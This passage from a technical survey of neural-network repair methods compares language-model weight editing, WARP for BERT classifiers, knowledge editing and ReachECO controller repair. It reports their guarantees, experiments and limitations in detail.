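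The theory also led to a better method for linear models. Since only corners can be the worst counterexamples, Boetius and colleagues constrained all the corners at once and solved the problem without a loop. They tested this on 100 small regression models that predict positions in a database. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72 of the models satisfied the specification after direct repair, compared with 58 after SpecRepair. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so SpecRepair missed at least 14 possible repairs. The loop can therefore fail even where it terminates in theory, if the training step cannot remove the counterexamples found so far.

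### A language model as the repair step

Two studies from November 2026 use a language model to change a network's weights, a technique called weight-space programming. The language model receives the weights as text and writes new ones as numbers in its answer. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses this technique in a loop with Storm, a model checker. Storm takes a mathematical model of an environment and a policy (a network that chooses an action in each state) and computes the probability that the policy meets a requirement.

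Gross's method has three steps:

1. The language model reads the code of the environment and the requirement, and writes all the weights of the policy network.
2. It sees up to 200 states in which the network's action is not optimal, and edits the weights. This repeats for up to five rounds, and the most accurate network goes forward.
3. Storm checks the network. If it fails, the language model sees the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 states and one simulated episode, then edits the weights again.

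Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. In the hardest task, a simulated taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. This requirement had to hold with probability 1. The network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and six outputs, with about 1,600 parameters.

All six runs on this task ended with a network that met the requirement, and in five of them the first network already did. In one of these five, the second step then broke it:

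| Stage | States with an optimal action | Probability of meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 37.9% | 1 |
| After repair on the dataset | 98.4% | 0 |
| After one round of feedback from Storm | not reported | 1 |

Accuracy gives every state the same weight, including states that the taxi never reaches. The first network made most of its errors in such states. The second was wrong in at most about 110 of 6,880 states, but it still failed every time from the starting state. Even 100% accuracy would not guarantee that the taxi finishes a job. Gross counts an action as optimal if success is still possible afterwards, so the taxi could keep choosing such actions and drive in circles.

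This is a clear example of a repair that looks excellent on test data and fails completely, but it is weaker evidence that language models are good at repair. Feedback from Storm repaired a network only this once in 24 runs, because the other networks already met their requirements when they reached the third step. Gross did not compare the method with gradient descent or fine-tuning. Of the language models' 95 answers, 40 had the wrong network shape, usually a row too many or too few in a matrix, although an automatic check caught these.

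Storm's result also applies only to the task it checks. Gross took six networks written for two taxi jobs, without the fuel rule, and tested them on three jobs. Four of the networks completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two never completed it.

### Repairing clinical networks without a verifier

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) asked a language model to find the fault as well as repair it. Their networks decide whether a request for head-and-neck radiotherapy can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Each has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and 433 parameters. A request needs a physicist if it breaks any of four rules, for example by setting a spinal cord dose limit below the lowest achievable dose.

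The researchers planted one flaw in each of 18 networks through the training data. In 12 networks, one rule never applied alone during training, so the network did not learn to enforce it when no other rule applied. In three, the spinal cord rule's threshold was off by 3 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. The last three had a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Another three networks had no planted flaw.

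Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights, but no data and no tools, not even to run code. It correctly identified the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks and missed two triggers. Its edits removed all 16 detected flaws. The researchers compared them with fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests, in two settings with five runs per network. They tested every repair on 416,809 requests:

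| Method | Networks repaired | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53, median 3 | none in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

Fine-tuning repaired more networks, including all three with triggers, and took about 0.6 or 3 seconds per run. Its training data contained the cases that each network got wrong, so it did not have to find the flaw. But the labels for this data were easy to produce, since the rules can be written as a short program. The main advantage of the language model's edits is that a person can read and check a change to three parameters.

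Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the networks with a shifted threshold by changing only one to three biases. The networks receive doses in units of 10 Gy, so a neuron with weight w on the lowest achievable dose, −w on the requested limit and bias b turns on when the limit is too low by more than −10b/w Gy. With w = 2 and b = −0.5, this threshold is 2.5 Gy. Changing b to 0 moves it to zero, the correct value.

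As a control, random edits of the same number and size left an average error of 51% in the affected region, so the repairs did not succeed by chance. However, simple statistics on the weights, chosen with knowledge of the flaw types, found the same rule and threshold flaws. Testing all 21 networks against the rules took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones.

The language model was least reliable when a network had nothing to repair. Of five healthy networks, including two from a pilot study, it correctly reported no flaw in only two without being forced to answer at its time or output limit. It wrongly reported a flaw in another, and its edit to two parameters broke 2,018 correct decisions. When forced to answer about a network with a trigger, it gave an edit that broke 1,181 correct decisions and left the trigger in place. In the pilot study, it also missed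 an unplanned second flaw in all four flawed networks.

None of these repairs has been proved correct. Nusrat and Nusrat tested each of the 16 successful repairs on about 20 million further requests and found no broken decisions in 12 of them. A complete verifier could determine whether the repairs are correct for networks this small. Nusrat and Nusrat expect formal methods would do better here, but they did not test any.

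### When the edited weights are too large

Some of the edits set weights as large as 20 million. A weight that large makes a ReLU act almost like a perfect switch, as a large γ does in REASSURE, and lets one neuron's output outweigh all the others. It is also too large for the standard 16-bit floating-point format, which many systems use to run networks faster and which has a maximum of 65,504.

Nusrat and Nusrat ran every edited network in 16-bit arithmetic, and every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed. These included two of the 16 successful repairs in the main experiment. In most of the failures, the numbers overflowed and the score became undefined. An undefined score does not count as above zero, so the network sent every request to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist. Accuracy fell to 24.8%, the share of requests that belonged in automated planning.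 One repair with weights of 50,000 partly failed, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

A proof in exact arithmetic would not have revealed this fault. Verifiers usually treat the network as a mathematical function, and these edits were mathematically correct on almost every request tested. Either the final check has to use the number format in which the network will run, or the repair has to limit the size of the new weights.

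## WARP: repairing a transformer text classifier

Most language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer text classifier such as BERT splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of encoder layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's vector using information from the others, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last encoder layer, a single vector represents the whole text, and one or two dense layers turn it into a score for each label.

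*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs transformer text classifiers by changing the dense layer just before the classification layer. Unlike RNNRepair, WARP does not retrain the whole network on new examples.

### No linear regions to work with

Attention determines how much one token's vector contributes to another's by multiplying numbers computed from both tokens and then applying softmax, which takes exponentials and divides each by their sum. Encoder layers also rescale each vector by the spread of its entries (layer normalisation), and BERT's feed-forward networks use a smooth function instead of the ReLU. None of these functions is affine on any region of inputs.

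*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) explains that earlier provable repair methods rely on holding fixed whether each ReLU is on or off. Without the linear regions this creates, correct outputs at the corners of a set of inputs do not guarantee correct outputs for the inputs in between. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) point out in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that exact solvers also have difficulty with transformers, because their exponentials and divisions lie outside linear arithmetic.

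Repair is easier for lists of individual inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's point repair works with any activation function, and repairing the last layer requires only the encoder's output for each input.

PRoViT, the method in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, repairs the last layer with a smaller linear program (LP) than usual. With 1,000 labels and vectors of 768 numbers, the usual LP has 769,000 unknowns. PRoViT changes only the weights of labels that occur in the repair set. It requires the correct label's new score to exceed both the new scores of the other labels in the set and the highest original score. This ensures that the correct label ranks first, because the scores of labels outside the set don't change. For 700 images with 14 labels, the LP has 10,766 unknowns, and the running time fell from 28,115 to 261 seconds.

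A variant that briefly fine-tunes the last layer before solving the LP took about an hour to correct the network's classifications of 10,000 images with artificial fog, frost, snow or extra brightness. Accuracy rose by 37.8 points on similar images and fell by 0.7 points on ordinary ones. On two convolutional networks, the same variant lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 46 and 78 points, even though it was repairing only 2,000 images. Nawas and colleagues don't explain the difference.

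### One layer further in

With two labels, only the difference between the two rows of last-layer weights affects the decision. BERT's last layer therefore has just 768 useful weights, apart from the bias. Hsu and colleagues argue that this is too few for a repair to correct many inputs while preserving many others. The preceding layer has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.

Let v be the vector that enters this layer, which stays fixed during the repair. The layer and the classifier then compute

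h = σ(Wv + b), s = W_c h + b_c

where σ is the activation function and s holds the scores. The gap is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, so a positive gap means a correct answer. WARP changes only W. Because σ bends, the gap is not linear in W, and WARP uses a first-order approximation:

gap(W + Δ) ≈ gap(W) + (w_y − w_k)ᵀ D Δ v

Here w_y and w_k are the rows of W_c for the correct label and the highest-scoring incorrect label, and the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes of σ at the current values.

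The same formula is exact in the decoupled networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur. WARP keeps the standard architecture, so the formula is only approximate. With ReLUs, it is exact until a neuron switches on or off or another label becomes the strongest rival. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, even the smallest change introduces some error.

### The quadratic program

A quadratic program minimises a quadratic cost under linear inequalities. In each round, WARP solves

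minimise (ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ

subject to two sets of conditions on the approximate gaps:

- at least 1 − ξᵢ for each input i to be repaired, with ξᵢ ≥ 0
- at least 0.3 for each input to be preserved

The vector β holds the unknowns that determine Δ. The program is convex, so a solver can find its minimum in polynomial time. The slack ξᵢ allows a round to leave a difficult input only partly repaired, with a penalty weighted by λ = 50. NNrepair has no such slack. WARP's preservation conditions have none either, so they can still make the program infeasible.

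After each round, WARP runs the real network on the repair inputs and stops if every gap is at least 1. Otherwise it recomputes the slopes at the new weights and solves again. The objective penalizes each round's change, not the total distance from the original weights, so WARP does not guarantee that its repair is the smallest.

To save time, WARP can restrict the change to a low-rank matrix, Δ = UB. The r columns of U are the output directions in which W responds most strongly, and B contains the unknowns. The default, r = 2, gives 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknowns. (Hsu and colleagues give 3,072, but that is the size of the rank-2 baseline they compare it with.) This is only twice the number of useful weights in the last layer, so the default uses little of the extra freedom that was the reason for repairing an earlier layer.

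When a tanh neuron's output is close to 1 or −1, its slope is almost zero, so the approximation predicts that changing its weights will have almost no effect. WARP therefore fine-tunes the repair layer and the last layer before the repair, using eight examples for up to 30 steps, and keeps the version whose gaps respond most strongly to weight changes. This step can alter all 592,130 parameters of the two layers, with no constraint on what else it changes.

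### One margin constraint by hand

Take a layer with a single tanh neuron and two labels:

h = tanh(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂), s₁ = h, s₂ = −h

The weights are (0.2, −0.2), the input vector is (1, 2) and the correct label is 1. The neuron's sum is −0.2 and the gap is 2 · tanh(−0.2) = −0.395, so the classifier is wrong. The gap rises by 1.922 per unit of the sum at this point, and the repair condition without slack is

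−0.395 + 1.922(Δ₁ + 2Δ₂) ≥ 1

or Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ ≥ 0.726. The changes with the smallest sum of squares are in proportion to the inputs: Δ₁ = 0.145 and Δ₂ = 0.290. The slack stays at zero because missing the target would cost far more than making this change.

| Round | Neuron's sum | Predicted gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.2 | – | −0.395 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 1 | 0.9996 |
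| 3 | 0.549 | 1 | 1.0000 |

The first round corrects the label but leaves the gap below the required margin of 1, because tanh flattens as its input grows. In exact arithmetic, every later round would also fall slightly short, so the loop would never end. In practice, the loop stops when rounding or the solver's tolerance brings the gap to at least 1.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for the repair inputs comes from the stopping test. If the loop ends early, every repair input has a true gap of at least 1, however large the approximation error. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the loop converges.

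The preservation conditions are weaker because they bound only the approximate gaps and the stopping test does not cover them. Hsu and colleagues therefore checked the real gaps afterwards. For sentiment classification, 798 of 800 preserved inputs met the margin with one model and 786 of 800 with the other. The exceptions had slightly smaller margins but kept their labels.

Running any network on a list of inputs gives the same kind of assurance, so Nawas and colleagues count fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the network classifies every listed image correctly. WARP adds explicit margins and a list of answers to preserve.

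Each repaired input also gets a certified radius:

ε = gap / (2L), L = ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖

where the norms measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector. No change to v shorter than ε can alter the label. In the example, L is 0.514 and ε is 0.97, while the nearest change of label is 1.51 away. The derivation contains a slip. It claims that the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance, but in the example the rate can reach 0.728. The gap is a difference of two scores, so its rate can be up to √2 times L. The 2 in the denominator more than covers this, and the radius remains valid.

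This radius applies to the vector v, not to the text, and WARP does not bound how far a changed word moves v. For one repaired sentiment classifier, all but five of 1,207 attack texts had vectors more than 20 radii from the nearest repaired vector. The certificates therefore cover almost none of the attacks that motivate the repair. Uddin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own proofs, where the smallest one-token swap moved the input about 324 times the certified radius.

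Hsu and colleagues also moved the repaired vectors in random directions. The label typically first changed at 25 times the guaranteed radius for one model and at 250 to 400 times for the other, and they conclude that the true robustness far exceeds the guarantee. But in 768 dimensions, a random step typically changes a linear score about 28 times less than an equally long step aimed at the decision boundary, so the test provides little evidence about robustness to deliberate attacks.

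### Tests on sentiment and entailment

Hsu and colleagues repaired BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, on two binary classification tasks: sentiment, using the same sentence dataset as RNNRepair, and entailment, which is deciding whether one text follows from another. The repair inputs came from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered to fool classifiers. BERT had 108 repair inputs for sentiment and 47 for entailment, and DistilBERT had 105 and 50. WARP also had to preserve 800 answers for sentiment and 200 for entailment.

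Hsu and colleagues chose all these inputs after the preparatory fine-tuning. The original classifiers had labelled 12 of the repair inputs correctly, so the fine-tuning caused the errors on those 12.

The baselines were fine-tuning of all layers and LoRA, which trains a low-rank change by gradient descent, here in the same layer as WARP. "General" texts are others that the classifier labelled correctly after the preparation, and "attack" texts are new ones from AdvGLUE:

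| Task and model | Method | Repair inputs correct | General texts correct | Attack texts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | WARP | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| | LoRA | 75.9% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| | All layers | 100% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| Sentiment, BERT | WARP | 100% | 92.7% | 64.7% |
| | LoRA | 91.9% | 98.0% | 60.0% |
| | All layers | 100% | 93.8% | 56.7% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | WARP | 100% | 83.8% | 44.1% |
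| | LoRA | 62.7% | 97.0% | 32.3% |
| | All layers | 100% | 80.8% | 36.3% |
| Entailment, BERT | WARP | 100% | 86.2% | 47.9% |
| | LoRA | 45.5% | 99.0% | 40.6% |
| | All layers | 100% | 87.4% | 40.1% |

WARP needed four to six rounds and at most 77 seconds. It kept every answer it was meant to preserve, while the baselines kept 97.5% to 100%. It also had the highest accuracy on attack texts in all four cases, improving on the original classifiers, which scored between 22% and 39%. On entailment, however, its accuracy remained below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

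On DistilBERT, WARP broke 172 of 2,000 other correct sentiment answers and 81 of 500 other correct entailment answers. The sentiment texts in this check, like the preserved ones, were Yelp reviews rather than sentences from the original dataset. LoRA broke far fewer answers but left many repair inputs misclassified. Hsu and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA and stopped training early, so better settings might have repaired more inputs.

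### More repairs, more constraints

A larger repair set helped with new attacks and harmed other answers. As the sentiment repair set for DistilBERT grew from 10 to 108 inputs, accuracy on attack texts rose from 33.2% to 69.0%, and accuracy on general texts fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. More preserved inputs had the opposite effect:

| Preserved inputs | General texts correct | Attack texts correct |
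|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

The classifier in the first row has the best result on attack texts, but it is useless. Its accuracy on general texts is 0.8%, which, with two labels, means that the repair reversed almost every answer. Before the quadratic program ran, the classifier was right on 20.9% of the attack texts, so reversing all its answers would score 79.1%. A high score on attack texts is therefore evidence of a good repair only if accuracy on general texts is also high.

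With 2,400 preserved inputs, the conditions outnumber the 1,536 unknowns, but inequalities can still have a solution in that case. When Hsu and colleagues reduced the rank to 1, however, the program became infeasible for BERT on entailment, and the resulting classifier kept only 1.2% of its general answers. Raising the rank to 32 brought no consistent gain, and repair took up to 989 seconds. The largest repair set had only 108 inputs, compared with PRoViT's 10,000, so it is unclear how many corrections WARP can make before the constraints conflict.

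### Knowledge editing in large language models

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a language model, and some of its methods also solve a constrained problem for one layer. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a weight matrix W in a feed-forward network as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k\* is the vector that enters W at the last token of the fact's subject, averaged over random preceding texts. The value v\* is an output of W that leads the model to state the new fact. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) writes out the problem for the new matrix Ŵ:

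minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

K and V hold the keys and values of existing knowledge. If W already fits these as well as possible, the solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), with C = KKᵀ

The output for another key k therefore shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) times a measure of the overlap between k and k\*. This measure is 1 for k\* itself and can be 0 for an unrelated key.

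According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), the constraint in knowledge editing holds exactly, while the objective only limits the disturbance to other knowledge. No individual fact has a guaranteed margin. The constraint also applies only to one layer's output for an averaged key, not to the model's answer to a question. WARP constrains the final scores and checks them on the real network, but it doesn't guarantee anything about unlisted texts either.

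A ROME edit also works in only one direction, so an edit to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" leaves "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" unchanged. *RepTran* notes that an editor is meant to write one known fact into the model, while a repair has to generalise from a group of misclassified inputs to others like them.

Many edits fail in realistic use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested sequential edits under conditions closer to real use. The edits succeeded 9.3% of the time on average, except with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%. Newer methods hold up better. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 medical edits. MEMIT, the successor to ROME that edits many facts together, left LLaMA models with a score of zero on general knowledge and arithmetic tests. *Beyond the Covariance Trap*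 (2026) reports that the performance of another recent method, RoSE, still declined between 20 and 40 edits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

A model can also be severely damaged even when its edits succeed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 successive edits with five pairs of models and methods. In three of them, the model fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though every edit succeeded and the usual checks on unrelated answers found no problems. With a cautiously tuned LoRA, the exam score did not change. But Anand also measured how strongly the model favored its stored answer over one in a supplied document. For facts that nobody had edited, this measure varied 36% less than before, which suggests that the model had become worse at distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones.

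### The largest models with proved repairs

The BERT model that WARP repaired has about 110 million parameters. Among repairs that constrain a model's outputs, the largest model in this literature is ViT-L/32, a vision transformer with roughly 300 million parameters. Nawas and colleagues repaired it with a proof that covers up to 10,000 listed images. Tao and Thakur had already made a proved edit to a BERT classifier before WARP, in their tests of PREPARED.

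If constraints on gradients also count, the largest repaired model is Llama 3, which Tao and Thakur edited with ProGrad. Even its smallest version has over a billion parameters. ProGrad's proofs do not cover the text that the model writes. *BlockCert* (2025) produces certificates for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but it does not repair the model, and its certificates cover only recorded prompts.

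## ReachECO: repairing a controller that acts over time

A controller chooses an action, the action changes the state of the system, and the controller then chooses again. Most of the repairs described so far impose a rule on a network's output for a given input, which can be too late for a controller. If a car is already approaching the car ahead too fast to stop, no output at that moment can prevent the crash, so the repair needs to correct an action several steps earlier.

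*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), presents ReachECO, a method that finds these earlier actions, changes them, and proves that the repaired controller is safe. The name combines "reachability" with "engineering change order", a circuit design term for a small correction to an existing circuit.

### Unsafe states and losing states

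One of the paper's benchmarks, adaptive cruise control (ACC), has just two state variables: the gap p to the car ahead, in metres, and the relative velocity v, in metres per second, which is negative when the gap is closing. Every 0.1 seconds the controller picks a relative acceleration a between −100 and 100 m/s² and holds it until the next step. Positive values mean braking. The next state is

p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005a, v′ = v + 0.1a

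(The limit is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so this is a test problem rather than a realistic car.)

Three sets of states matter for the repair:

- The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur, here those with a gap below zero.
- The reachable set contains every state that the system can enter from its initial states under a given controller.
- The losing set contains every state from which no choice of actions can keep the system out of the unsafe set forever.

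Under full braking, the gap shrinks by another v²/200 metres, which is 2 metres at a closing speed of 20 m/s. A car 1 metre behind at that speed is therefore in a losing state, because it will crash even if it brakes fully.

If the losing set is known, correcting single outputs is enough, because the rule "never choose an action that leads into the losing set" applies to one step at a time. But for most systems this set is unknown. Computing it exactly can be intractable, and the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

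Single-step repair works well when the safety rule concerns the output itself. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) repairs one layer of a network that sets the ankle angle of a powered prosthesis, for example to limit how quickly the control signal can change. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) adds constraints on a model's prediction of how the system will respond to an action, and can change several layers. But a safe prediction for one step does not guarantee that a safe action will be available at the next.

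### Controllers made of cells

ReachECO requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and assigns one action to each. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) describes a kind of network with this property, the DWC. A DWC first applies thermometer encoding, which compares each input with a list of thresholds and outputs one bit per threshold. The bit is 1 if the input has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. With thresholds at 0, 2 and 4 metres, a gap of 3 metres becomes 1, 1, 0.

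The bits then pass through layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits from the previous layer and returns one of its 64 stored bits. After the last layer, the controller counts the 1s assigned to each action variable and converts the count into a value. Two states between the same thresholds produce the same bits, so they receive the same action. The controller is a Boolean circuit, but developers can still train it by gradient descent with approximate gradients.

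This structure makes verification easier because a verifier only has to look up the action of each cell in a DWC, whereas for an ordinary network it has to bound the outputs over a region of inputs. DWCs scored about as well as ordinary networks on four of five simulated robot tasks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, their median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks.

### From a failed proof to an earlier action

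ReachECO starts with a forward pass that encloses the initial states in boxes, each inside one policy cell. For each box and its action, it computes a second box that contains every possible next state, splits this box along the cell borders and continues from the pieces. Together, the boxes contain every state the system can reach and may include some it can't.

ReachECO also encloses all the states between two steps, a set called the tube. Suppose the gap between the cars is 0.1 metres and closes at 5 m/s. After a 0.1-second step of full braking, the gap is again 0.1 metres, but halfway through the step it was −0.025 metres. The cars collided, even though the gap looks safe at both ends of the step.

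A small example shows how a repair works. Let the cells be 2 metres wide in gap and 5 m/s wide in velocity, with velocity borders at −21, −16, −11 and so on. The faulty controller coasts (a = 0) in every cell along the way:

| Step | Gap (m) | Relative velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 to 5.0 | −20 to −19 |
| 1 | 2.6 to 3.1 | −20 to −19 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.2 | −20 to −19 |
| 3 | −1.4 to −0.7 (collision) | −20 to −19 |

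The box at step 2 fails because its action leads to a collision. ReachECO turns the box into an obligation, a pair (B, h) that requires h safe steps from box B, with h initially 1. ReachECO tries other actions, but even full braking leaves a gap between −0.9 and −0.2 metres. Since every action ends in the unsafe set, ReachECO adds the box to its list of known losing states.

ReachECO then backtracks to the box at step 1 and raises h to 2, because the new actions must also carry the car past the point where it crashed. Braking at half strength and then at full strength gives a final gap between −0.15 and 0.55 metres, which is not good enough. Full braking in both steps gives

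- a gap of 1.1 to 1.7 metres and a velocity of −10 to −9 m/s after one step
- a gap of 0.6 to 1.3 metres and a velocity of 0 to 1 m/s after two

so the obligation is met. Starting with a = 80 and then braking fully works too. ReachECO stores every safe continuation it finds instead of committing to one, which leaves more freedom to combine this repair with others.

An action may lead to several boxes in different cells, and each box needs its own safe continuation. The search therefore resembles a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent picks the next box. If ReachECO backtracks to step 0 and still finds no safe continuation, it returns "unknown". After a successful repair, it resumes the forward pass from the earliest step that the change could affect.

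The more losing states ReachECO can already identify, the less it has to search. If it had already identified the box at step 2 as losing, it would have rejected coasting at step 1 immediately, with h = 1. Kresse and colleagues measured this effect on five ACC controllers with initial gaps of up to 30 metres. Verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO did not collect losing states, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it had the exact formula for the losing set.

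For initial gaps of up to 100 metres, the search has to look 11 or more steps ahead. This was infeasible with 11 possible actions at each step, so the search tried only full braking as an alternative. This restriction works for this task, but it means a person supplied the remedy in advance.

### Conflicting corrections in one cell

Each cell has a single action, but boxes from different failures can lie in the same cell and need different actions. Near an obstacle, for example, one box might require a left turn and another a right turn. ReachECO gives all the stored continuations to CP-SAT, a constraint solver, which must choose one action per cell. These actions must be safe for the box where each repair starts and for every box that follows from it. The solver looks for a solution close to the original controller.

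If there is no solution, ReachECO moves the conflicting repairs one step further back, where their boxes may lie in different cells. A repair that starts at step 0 can't move back. ReachECO never discards such a repair, but it may discard others to make room for it. If the repairs that start at step 0 conflict with one another, ReachECO again returns "unknown".

The result is a list of cells with new actions. For a cell q, let g_q(x) be 1 if the state x lies in q and 0 otherwise, and let Δ_q be the change to the controller's count of ones. The repaired controller computes

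π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) · Δ_q

before it converts the count into an action. In the braking example, one repaired cell covers gaps of 2 to 4 metres and velocities of −21 to −16 m/s. Its g_q needs only four threshold bits that the controller has already computed: the gap exceeds 2 but not 4, and the velocity exceeds −21 but not −16. An AND of these conditions selects the correction from a small memory, and an adder applies it.

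ReachECO leaves the controller bit-for-bit unchanged outside the repaired cells, whereas a REASSURE patch fades out over a narrow band around its region. The ReachECO patch runs in parallel with the original circuit and adds no delay.

### Soundness, termination and completeness

ReachECO is sound, meaning that if it returns a controller, no path from the initial states enters the unsafe set during the certified number of steps. The certificate has no time limit if the boxes at some step all lie inside the boxes of the step before, because the system can then never leave the area already checked. For tasks with a goal, the certificate covers each path only until that path reaches the goal.

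This theorem holds only if the boxes and tubes include every possible state and the method rechecks every step that a repair may have affected. Kresse and colleagues also account for floating-point errors, which can undermine other tools' proofs. But the theorem applies only to the equations of motion. In the ACC benchmark, the car ahead drives at constant speed, so the proof does not cover the case where that car brakes.

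ReachECO's termination theorem guarantees that it always stops, with either a certified controller or "unknown". Counterexample-guided loops for ordinary networks have no such general guarantee. The proof uses the fact that finitely many cells and alternative actions allow only finitely many controllers. Each failure adds a constraint that rules out the current controller. Discarding old constraints could make some controllers possible again, but ReachECO discards them only when replacing them with a constraint that it will keep permanently, so it can't cycle through the same controllers forever. The theorem also assumes a finite limit on the number of steps, subroutines that all terminate, and a solver that finds a joint solution whenever one exists. It gives no useful limit on the running time, since the number of possible controllers grows exponentially with the number of cells.

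ReachECO is complete in the sense that it finds a repair if some controller with the same cells and actions passes ReachECO's check from every initial box. A controller that is safe in reality doesn't count if the boxes are too coarse to show it. The full theorem also requires the search to try every action of the controller, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". A weaker version covers searches that try only some actions, as long as these include the ones the safe controller would take. A result of "unknown" therefore doesn't prove that the task is impossible. An LP solver's report that no repair exists is stronger, at least for the weights it may change.

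### Results on three benchmarks

ReachECO certified every controller in the experiments:

| Benchmark | Controllers | Certified for | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, losing set known | 5 | unlimited time | 91 on average | 2 s |
| ACC, losing set unknown | 5 | unlimited time | 153 on average | 19 s |
| Docking2D | 3 | until docked | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 min |
| Car2D | 1 | until the goal | 39 | 42 s |

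Before the repair, the five ACC controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs. When ReachECO was given the losing set, the repaired controllers never crashed, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The initial boxes covered about 96% of the safe states with a closing gap of up to 100 metres. All these boxes lay outside the true losing set, even in the runs where ReachECO was not given that set, so choosing them required knowing beforehand where safe driving was possible.

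Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with four other methods on this task. Two of them fine-tune the controller on failures found by a verifier, either BBReach for DWCs or NCubeV for ReLU networks. Another uses NCubeV to find faulty regions and REASSURE to patch them. STLGym continues the original training with a reward for keeping a distance from the car ahead. Action changes are on a scale where full braking is 1:

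| Method | Controller | Losing set known | Certified | Time | States with a new action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | DWC | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| BBReach and fine-tuning | DWC | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| NCubeV and fine-tuning | ReLU | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| NCubeV and REASSURE | ReLU | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, braking only | DWC | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
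| STLGym | ReLU | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because both start from the same kind of controller. Fine-tuning changed almost every action, while ReachECO changed one in twelve. The comparison with ReLU networks is harder to interpret. Kresse and colleagues state that ReachECO changes behaviour less than fine-tuning does, but its average change is the same as that of fine-tuning with NCubeV, although it changes the action in fewer states. REASSURE changed the least, partly because its network was safer to begin with. Its repair has no certificate because NCubeV cannot process the patched architecture, so the table does not show whether the repair is correct.

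In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point and obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The four state variables and a path of more than 850 one-second steps make this hard to verify. No entry in a 2025 verification competition certified the whole initial region, even though that region was smaller than the one used here. The third controller was safe in only 75.9% of test runs before the repair. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total, and the controller's reward rose slightly. Although the patch changes few cells, it adds about 6,400 lookup tables to the controller's original 6,878.

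The second Docking2D controller passed without repair, but it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of test runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the docking point. The certificate covers only the chosen initial region, and the failing runs started outside it.

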